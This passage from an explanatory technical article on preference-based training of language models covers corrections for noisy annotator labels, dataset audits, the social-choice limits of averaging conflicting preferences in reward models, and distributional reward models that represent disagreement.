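Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down the same formula in 2024, as the negative log-likelihood of the recorded label under the flip model, and rejected it as biased. "Unbiased" has a different meaning in each paper. Robust DPO is unbiased in that its average loss equals the clean loss, while the 2026 loss is unbiased in that, with enough data, the best-fitting model is the one that clean labels would have produced.

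In practice, the losses differ in how they treat a label that the model strongly contradicts. The table shows how strongly one pair pushes the scores towards the recorded choice at a flip rate of 0.2. A negative gap means the model currently favours the other response.

| Loss | Gap of +1 | Gap of −1 | Gap of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
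| Robust DPO | 0.60 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| IPO | −1.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |
| Unbiased DPO (2026) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Under the 2026 loss, a label has almost no effect on training once the model favours the other response by five points. Robust DPO, by contrast, gives that label more weight than ordinary DPO does. The 2026 loss's approach is sensible if the label is wrong, but if the model is wrong, perhaps because it has learned to favour confident-sounding answers, a label that could correct it will have almost no effect.

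### Filtering, relabelling and weighting

Developers can also look for wrong labels directly, usually by training a reward model and flagging labels that don't match its predictions. They can then drop the flagged pairs, reverse their labels or give them less weight. Some developers count how many of several reward models predict the opposite label, and others use the training loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) was an early attempt to handle incorrect and ambiguous labels in reward-model training. According to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, its remedies included label smoothing, flipping some labels and adding an adaptive margin to the loss.

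All these methods use a reward model's predictions as evidence of whether a label is correct, so they work worst where those predictions are least accurate. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of 1,000 pairs. The reward model picks the better response in 90% of the 800 easy pairs, but in only 40% of the other 200, because the better response in those pairs looks worse at first sight.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
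|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs at the start | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels at the start | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Pairs left after dropping flagged ones | 592 | 88 | 680 |
| Wrong labels among those left | 16 (3%) | 24 (27%) | 40 (6%) |
| Correct labels dropped | 64 | 96 | 160 |
| Wrong labels after reversing flagged ones instead | 80 (10%) | 120 (60%) | 200 (20%) |

Filtering cuts the overall error rate from 20% to 6%, but it also removes 60% of the correct labels on hard pairs and raises the error rate among the hard pairs that remain. Reversing every flagged label replaces the annotators' judgements with the reward model's predictions. In this example, that leaves the total number of errors unchanged and concentrates them in the hard pairs. Developers can reduce the damage by reversing a label only when the reward model strongly favours the other response, but this doesn't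 help on pairs where the model strongly favours the worse response.

The example also assumes that the reward model and the annotators make unrelated mistakes. A reward model trained on the same labels may have memorised some of the errors it is supposed to find. Scoring each pair with a model trained on the rest of the data prevents this, but that model can still learn habits that annotators share.

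Sending the flagged pairs to a second annotator is safer than letting the reward model decide. If that annotator is also right 80% of the time, 104 wrong labels remain, an error rate of 10.4%. Using three annotators on every pair would give the same error rate but require 3,000 judgements instead of 1,320. On the hard pairs, though, three annotators would leave 10.4% of labels wrong, compared with 23% when only flagged pairs go to a second annotator.

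### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers usually test these methods by reversing labels on purpose, so that they know how many are wrong. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model as the source of correct labels for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue. They generated eight responses to each prompt with a smaller language model and grouped the responses into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the reward model, added errors and trained the smaller model with DPO. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's.

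Additional labelling errors did more damage when the error rate was already high. Raising the error rate by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly at a 45% error rate. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model did not generally help, and increasing dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made the results worse.

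Gao and colleagues compared errors spread evenly over all pairs with two kinds that are more common on close pairs, where the two responses have similar scores. All three kinds did similar harm at the same error rate. Dropping close pairs helped against the errors concentrated there, even though the most effective filters removed over half of the data. It didn't help against evenly spread errors, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. Very strict filtering made the results worse in every case. The filter's scores came from the reward model that defined the correct labels, so a developer without such a model should expect smaller gains.

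Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film reviews. A language model had to continue each review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, reversed each label with a probability of 0.4 and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 out of 1, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Robust DPO scored 0.99, as high as DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model, label smoothing scored higher than ordinary training (0.87 against 0.78), and the robust correction again scored highest, at 0.94. The task suits the correction unusually well, since sentiment is a simple quality that thousands of pairs share and the researchers knew the flip rate.

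The 2026 study by Wang, Liu and colleagues used human preference data for dialogue and summaries, reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, and had GPT-5 compare each trained model with its starting point. These are the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B, the larger of the two models in that part of the study:

| Loss | Dialogue, 0% / 20% / 40% reversed | Summaries, 0% / 20% / 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
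| Conservative DPO | 85.3 / 80.2 / 70.9 | 69.6 / 61.0 / 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 / 89.3 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 80.3 / 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 |
| Unbiased DPO (2026) | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

Dr. DPO comes from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which applies distributionally robust optimisation, a way of training for the worst case among datasets similar to the actual one. The 2026 loss had the best average, but it beat Dr. DPO by only 0.6 points on this model and 2.8 on the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B. Dr. DPO was clearly better than the 2026 loss on summaries with 40% of labels reversed. The table gives no margins of error, and IPO's win rate on dialogue rose when a fifth of the labels were made wrong, so differences of a few points may well be due to chance.

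The effects were smaller for separate reward models. Wang, Liu and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 20 responses. With the standard loss on Llama-3.2-3B, reversing 20% of the labels lowered the win rate by only 1.7 points on dialogue and 3 on summaries. The flip model predicts such a small drop, since picking the best response depends only on the ranking. The smaller model's win rate on dialogue fell further, from 63.4% to 55.5%. On the larger model, the average win rate over both tasks and all three flip rates was 75.5% with the standard loss, 75.7% with either label smoothing or the robust correction, and 79.4% with the 2026 loss.

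### An audit of open datasets

Reversing labels shows the effects of errors, but not how common errors are in developers' datasets. Gao and colleagues write that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy, and Wang, Liu and colleagues repeat the figure. For human labels, the figure is based on the study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, in which pairs of judges disagreed 19–37% of the time. If both judges are equally likely to be wrong, these disagreement rates imply error rates of 11–25% under the accuracy formula.

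Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, audited five open preference datasets by scoring both responses in every pair with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and Nvidia's HelpSteer, the response labelled as preferred scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The rate was higher in the fifth, a collection of code, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot.

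Some of the 20–30% disagreement in these figures may come from the reward model's errors rather than wrong labels. If agreement is 75%, a quarter of the labels are wrong if the reward model is perfect, but only about 14% are wrong if the model is right 85% of the time and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels. All the labels could even be correct, if the model is wrong on a quarter of the pairs. Close calls also produce disagreement without anyone making a mistake. The settings that Gao and colleagues published imply that labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula itself would contradict their reward model's ranking on about 21% of summary pairs and 29% of dialogue pairs. GPT-4 chose the labels in UltraFeedback, so errors there aren't evidence about human annotators.

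Djuhera and colleagues then used the scores to build a smaller dataset from all five. Their first version kept only well-written prompts and pairs whose recorded choice had the higher score, among other conditions. It was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the originals, and a Llama model trained on it scored slightly higher on average across 14 benchmarks (54.2 against 54.0). But it did worse at following instructions, on the harder of two mathematics tests and at coding. The filter had removed many useful examples. By their count, information-seeking prompts made up 48.6% of TuluDPO but 28.5% of the filtered set, and reasoning prompts made up 19.0% of TuluDPO but 5.8% of the filtered set.

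Adding back 20,000 examples, mostly mathematics and code, raised the average benchmark score to 56.0. The 17,000 mathematics and code pairs were still included only if the reward model's scores matched their labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the mismatched pairs would have helped. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and code, so a dataset that improves those scores may not represent people's preferences any better.

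### When the assumptions fail

Developers don't know the flip rate, but they can estimate it by paying for a second label on some pairs. In the worked budget, second labels on 1,000 pairs would cost about $3,100. An observed agreement rate of 63% would put the flip rate between roughly 22% and 28%. The estimate is too high if some disagreements are legitimate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues instead tried four flip rates on Bai and colleagues' dialogue data and found that the lowest, 10%, worked best. When Dsouza and Kovatchev's students relabelled pairs from the same dataset, they agreed on about 72%, excluding ties, which implies a flip rate of 17%.

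Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that the exact flip rate matters little for their loss, because training still reaches the right answer when the assumed rate is too high. Their proof assumes that careful annotators would all choose the same response. If 70% of careful annotators prefer one response and nobody makes a mistake, the correct gap is 0.85. Assuming a flip rate of 0.2 widens it to 1.61, and assuming 0.3 makes it grow without limit, because errors at that rate would account for the whole minority. Robust DPO exaggerates the gap in the same way. Overestimating the rate is therefore harmless on arithmetic questions, where careful annotators agree, but it can make a divided opinion about style look unanimous.

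Error rates also probably vary between pairs. A single flip rate of 0.2 corrects too much where only 5% of labels are wrong and too little where 35% are, although the scores keep the right order in both cases. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest setting the flip rate at least as high as the error rate on the worst pairs, which relies on the same assumption of unanimity. No flip rate below 0.5 can correct a pair that most annotators get wrong, like the number theory question with the convincing but unsuitable algorithm.

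Errors that lean in one direction are worse, because the correction can amplify them. Suppose that the longer response is better in half of all pairs. Annotators overlook it in 10% of the cases where it is better, but choose it in 30% of the cases where it is worse. The average error rate is 20%, and the longer response wins 60% of the labels instead of 50%. Applying the flip formula in reverse gives (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 67%, which is further from the true 50% than the raw 60%. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators gave more permissive harm ratings, which would be another bias of this kind if the finding holds up. Correcting such a bias requires a separate error rate for each direction, which a developer can estimate only from pairs with verified labels.

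### Artificial errors and real annotators

Deliberately reversed labels satisfy all of these assumptions, except that the flip rate is not known in some of the tests. Large gains at a 40% flip rate are therefore weak evidence about real annotators, whose error rates are probably lower and whose mistakes are less evenly spread. The reversals also add to errors already in the dataset. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, reversing 40% of all labels at random leaves 44% wrong, well into the range where Gao and colleagues found that small increases do the most damage.

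The results without added labelling errors are more relevant. On Bai and colleagues' data, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues report that robust DPO improved a Llama-2-7b model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. In the 2026 study, with no labels reversed, the unbiased loss beat ordinary DPO by 5.4 points on dialogue and 14.1 on summaries. On UltraFeedback, with 8-billion-parameter models, it won by 8.9 points with Llama and 4.3 with Qwen, though those labels came from GPT-4.

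Some of this gain may not come from correcting wrong labels. IPO makes no correction for errors, yet it beat ordinary DPO on the unaltered summaries by 14.3 points, slightly more than the unbiased loss did. DPO may have pushed the score gaps too far on that dataset, a problem that a different loss can reduce even when every label is correct. Language models also judged all of these comparisons, so a loss that favours a style they rate highly would look better at correcting errors than it is.

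A direct test would use response pairs that have both ordinary annotators' labels and carefully verified ones. Researchers could train one model on the ordinary labels, one on the same labels with a corrected loss, and one on the verified labels, then have people judge the models' responses. If the correction works, the second model should close much of the gap between the other two, on hard pairs as well as easy ones. None of these studies ran that comparison.

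## Why averaging fails when preferences conflict

Correcting for random errors doesn't resolve conflicting preferences, because people would still disagree even if every label were accurate. A developer who trains a single model has to favour one side or find a compromise. Standard reward models settle this automatically, using a rule that can produce results few people would choose.

### Conflict between people and between criteria

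Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door without the key. One response gives instructions and the other suggests calling a locksmith. All 100 annotators might agree that the first is more helpful and the second is more harmless. If the developer asks 60 of them which response is more helpful and the other 40 which is more harmless, then pools the labels, the instructions win 60 to 40. These labels conflict because the two criteria favor different responses. If the developer instead asks all 100 which response they would want, and 60 choose the instructions, the labels conflict because the annotators disagree.

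Once the developer drops the question and the annotator's identity from the data, the two cases are identical. Both leave 60 labels for one response and 40 for the other, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, in each case. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", a term it uses for anything that affects a preference but that the reward model doesn't receive, including random errors.

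A written policy can settle which criterion takes priority for questions about locks, but when the conflict is between people, the developer has to decide how much each side's wishes should count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effects of pooling criteria in Bai and colleagues' data, where annotators judged about half of the pairs for helpfulness and the rest for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both. They then checked how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher in pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

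| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Matched annotators' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but still preferred a quarter of the harmful responses. Conflict between the criteria is a plausible reason, but the two halves of the dataset come from different conversations, so a better reward model might have learned from the prompt which criterion to apply. The experiment can't separate the effect of mixing the labels from the model's failure to detect a dangerous request.

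### A mild majority and a strong minority

Preferences can also differ in strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, aid for students from low-income families. But a minority depend on that information.

Suppose response A leaves the grant out and response B includes it. 60% of users value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If all users choose the response they value more, A wins 60% of the labels and scores 0.405 points higher. But B has the higher average utility, at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, compared with 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 for A.

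The labels would look the same if the majority had the strong preference. If 60% valued A at 1 and B at 0, while 40% valued A at 0.9 and B at 1, average utility would be 0.96 for A and 0.40 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always rank responses by average utility, even with unlimited data.

Using the strength of each preference would help, but most developers discard it. On HelpSteer2-Preference's scale, if 60% of annotators say A is slightly better (1 point) and 40% say B is much better (3 points), the average favours B by 0.6 points.

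Inconsistent answers can also reveal how strong a preference is, because people who barely prefer A won't choose it every time. Suppose each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores equal to 10 times that user's utilities. Users in the majority would then choose A only 73% of the time, while those in the minority would almost always choose B. A would receive 44% of the labels, so B would score higher. If the developer asked everyone the same question five times and kept each person's most frequent answer, A would win again, with 53% of the labels. Repeating questions helps remove accidental errors, but here it also removes the evidence that the majority only slightly prefers A.

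Averaging does no harm when hidden context affects all responses in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted scores rank responses by average utility if the differences between people's valuations behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every response. The grant example violates this condition because A's value varies from 0 to 1, while B's varies only from 0.9 to 1.

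### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Saying that B has the higher average utility assumes that a point of utility means the same for both groups. Choices alone can't establish this, because if people always choose the response they value more, multiplying one person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices. In the grant example, A would have the higher average if a point on the minority's scale were worth less than 0.15 points on the majority's. That seems unlikely when the minority may miss out on money for college, but this judgement comes from knowing what the grant does, not from the labels.

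Averaging also assumes that a gain for one person makes up for an equal loss to another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first response. One comparison per annotator is not enough to take equality into account, because each response gets 50% of the choices both when nobody has a preference and when the population is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. According to studies that Halpern and colleagues review, two comparisons per annotator can be enough under certain conditions.

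Giving strong preferences more weight gives people a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The minority in the grant example has a real need, but on other questions the people with the strongest feelings may be fanatics.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

With more than two responses, fitting Bradley–Terry scores amounts to holding an election under a known voting rule, the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another response:

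$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

where $z$ is a response drawn at random from those the developer compares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores put responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores. They assume unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model free to give every response its own score. Their version of the loss includes a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists.

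Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

A higher score raises the predicted win rate against every opponent, so the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. This result has been traced to a 1929 paper by mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

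A response's Borda score depends on which other responses the developer includes. In the grant example, suppose the language model also produces B′, a wordier version of B that everyone likes slightly less. The majority ranks the responses A, B, B′ and the minority ranks them B, B′, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats B′, so its average is 70%. B now scores about 0.3 points above A, although no one's preference between A and B has changed. If the extra response were instead a slightly worse version of A, A would average 80% and B 40%.

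Language models often phrase the same answer in several ways, so the number of paraphrases in the sample can affect which answer the developer rewards. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider this an important weakness for chatbots. Researchers have since proposed giving similar responses less weight, but the developer then has to decide how close two responses must be to count as similar.

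The Borda count also favours responses that do reasonably well against many alternatives over ones that some people love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues describe the result as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, but note the usual criticism that it rewards blandness. A developer may want broadly acceptable answers to medical questions, but favouring broad acceptability in poems may remove everything distinctive.

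### Majorities that form a cycle

Sometimes the majority's preferences don't form a ranking at all. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as follows:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotator 1 ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, annotator 2 ranks them B, C, A, and annotator 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, by two to one each time.

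If two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce those preferences. A two-to-one majority corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. This is impossible because the three gaps must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair, although the majority's actual share is 67%.

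Equal scores look like indifference, even though every annotator has a clear favourite. The scores also depend on how often each pair is compared. If the developer compares A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A moves to the top, about 0.27 points above B, with C in between. Comparing B with C twice as often would put B on top instead.

Economists and political scientists have studied such problems for decades in social choice theory, which deals with combining individual preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. They give an example with 23 voters in which the majorities also form a cycle:

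| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | A | B | C | C |
| Middle | B | C | C | A | B |
| Worst | C | B | A | B | A |

C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places (here C) and compares the remaining two. B wins under ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's 12 to 11 win over B. Theorists commonly use all three rules, so a developer can't avoid choosing among them by deferring to the data.

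Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy four conditions without making one person a dictator. The method must accept any set of individual rankings and always produce a complete, transitive collective ranking. It must also put A above B whenever everyone does, and its ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues draw the practical lesson that other options must be allowed to influence the ranking of A and B. That influence needn't come from near-copies of an option, since some voting rules are immune to them.

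Raters may also answer strategically, a problem known from voting theory. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The first person can lower the average to 4, closer to their true rating, by reporting 0 instead of 3. Paid annotators usually have little reason to do this, but organised users who want to change a chatbot's political answers might.

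### A lower score for the response everyone prefers

Real reward models can rank a response below one that everyone considers worse, which the Borda count never does. This can happen because they calculate scores from features of the text, so a change that raises one response's score also affects others.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. They assumed that each annotator's preferences also follow such a sum, with different weights, and that the developer knows everyone's complete ranking. Under these assumptions, they proved that a wide class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can violate two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if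 majority preferences between pairs of responses form a ranking that the reward model can represent, the scores reproduce that ranking.

A simplified version of their counterexample has two features. Two-thirds of annotators value the sum of the features, and the other third want only to minimize feature 1.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to two-thirds | Value to one-third | Fitted score |
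|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | about 0.94 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | about 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | slightly below 0 |

The data also contain near-copies of a and b, which the table leaves out. The two groups rank a, b and c in opposite orders, and the best compromise gives feature 1 a weight of about 0.47 and feature 2 a weight close to zero. Everyone prefers c′ to c, because c′ has less of feature 1 and more of feature 2. But the reward model scores c′ lower than c, because it gives feature 2 so little weight.

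In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a wide score gap produces a high loss whichever way it points, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Training then uses those small weights to fit the large or frequent differences, and a small difference that everyone agrees on has little influence.

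Ge and colleagues show that training on majority verdicts instead of individual labels restores majority consistency, but that no rule using only those verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality in their setting. Their paper and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offer other rules that satisfy both conditions.

More flexible reward models can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the Pareto result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer. They also apply it to conflicts between criteria by treating each criterion as a voter, so a response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still score higher. They recover Pareto optimality for weighted sums, but not majority consistency, in an idealised setting where comparisons are equally long and point evenly in all directions of the feature space.

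Ge and colleagues' theorem shows that reward models aren't guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences, but it isn't clear how often deployed models override them. The linear and polynomial counterexamples both put the misranked responses extremely close together, so choosing the wrong one would make almost no difference to users. Real reward models also have far more than two features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and training usually adjusts the features too. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods.

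### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible damage as a ratio. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve by the average utility of the model that training produces. A training method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. The best possible distortion is 1, while a distortion of 3 means that users could end up with a third of the average utility they might have had.

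They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the goal is the highest average, and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. A number β controls how decisive people are. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is $\sigma(\beta\,[u(x) - u(y)])$, where $u$ is that person's utility. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength in RLHF.)

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

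$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited people. The reason is that some valuable responses can look average. Take β = 5 and suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special response wins about half of its comparisons, because the minority chooses it almost every time and the majority still chooses it 38% of the time. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but every comparison in the data looks like a coin toss.

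Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model is at most the square of this bound. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis, so the same limits apply to it.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
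| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allows a rough estimate of β for real annotators. It implies that people choose their usual favourite about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. If the two responses in a typical pair differ by a fifth of the utility scale, β is about 7. No method could then guarantee a distortion below 3.5, and the limit for RLHF would be about 12. Both figures are for the worst possible population, so ordinary losses could be much smaller.

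The penalty can make RLHF's worst-case distortion far larger, growing exponentially in β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks two other responses in the wrong order. Because the penalty keeps the language model from switching to the popular response, training shifts it toward the one of the other two with much lower average utility. This is another reason to use on-policy data, although they leave open how large RLHF's distortion is when the compared responses come from the starting model itself. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, matches the lowest possible distortion with or without the penalty.

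### The case for a single score

A single score is simple to use because the developer needs only one reward model, can use existing training software, and does not need to know who the annotators are. The theorems show what a developer may lose by using a single score, but not whether a more complicated method would be worth the added complexity.

Ouyang and colleagues found that single scores also predict preferences fairly well, even those of annotators left out of training. Halpern and colleagues accept that the approach has worked where evaluators largely agree. This defence holds for many everyday prompts, since a worst case is weak evidence about a typical one, but it fails where preferences conflict. In the grant example, the reward model predicts exactly the right share of votes, 60%, and still gives the higher score to the response with the lower average utility, so higher accuracy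 on held-out labels would not reveal the problem.

The strongest practical argument for a shared default is that a chatbot has to answer new users before it knows anything about them, and some institutions need one system for everybody. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups with very different preferences might build separate systems, but they note that these could divide people unnecessarily and come into conflict with each other, and that a national government may want a single system for all its citizens. According to Halpern and colleagues, personalisation can also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

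The theorems don't remove the need for a default response, but that need doesn't justify choosing the default by pooling anonymous labels. A developer could serve everyone the same response but choose it by a different rule or under a published policy. For the college chatbot, mentioning the Pell Grant is the better default even though 60% of users would vote against it, because those users would only have to read an extra paragraph, while the others could miss out on a grant if it were left out.

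## Training methods that represent conflicting preferences

Developers can train on information that ordinary preference labels leave out, such as how widely opinions vary, who holds them or which criterion each label refers to. This lets them avoid settling conflicts with an anonymous average, but someone must still decide how the language model should act when people want different things.

### Scores with a spread

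A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, so it can show that a response divides people. The version that Zhang and colleagues built outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. It treats each annotator's opinion of a response as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. For responses A and B, the difference between an annotator's two opinions is then also normally distributed:

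$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The researchers include the correlation $\rho$ because someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, they set $\rho$ according to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label matches the share of annotators who chose it.

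Suppose two responses have the same mean and $\rho$ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. If both are 2, it predicts 14% ties, with 30% of annotators strongly preferring each response. A Bradley–Terry model would give a score gap of zero in both cases.

To find contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations from the gap between the means. A low result suggests that opinions vary a lot compared with the gap. They measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diverging pair as more contested than a randomly chosen non-diverging one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

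On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model detected annotator disagreement with an AUROC of 0.615. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels, with a small score gap taken as the sign of disagreement, reached only 0.458. This is worse than guessing, possibly because pairs that annotators agree to call a tie also have small gaps. The two models predicted annotators' choices about equally well (66.4% and 66.3%), so modelling the spread did not reduce accuracy.

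An AUROC of 0.615 is still weak. If the model's scores for diverging and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, flagging the fifth of pairs that look most contested would catch roughly 30% of the diverging pairs, compared with 20% for random flagging. Ratings of single responses may be more informative. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, compared with 0.582 for the mean-and-variance model, but it was less accurate at predicting preferences.

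Training the mean-and-variance model requires several annotators per pair and a record of how strong each preference was, but it doesn't require knowing who the annotators were. The tests used real disagreement between annotators. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't train a language model with their reward models, so the results show better detection of conflict but don't establish whether responses would improve.

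### What anchors add

If labels record only which response won, the means and spreads have no fixed scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted win probabilities unchanged. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change them either. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs prevent the doubling, because it would turn slight preferences into strong ones, but they need labels that record ties or preference strength, which many datasets lack.

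Fang and colleagues add two anchor labels to each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of passing them, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to those probabilities. The standard deviation and the mean are then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

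For example, the thresholds could be −1 and 1. If 84% of opinions place a response above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two anchors therefore identify how good people think a response is on average and how much they disagree about it.

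This works if the anchor labels come from the same spread of opinions as the comparisons, but in the experiments they came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 acting as a judge. A single machine-generated score for each response doesn't show how people disagree, so the anchors may have partly trained the reward model to represent its own uncertainty about the AI system's grade.

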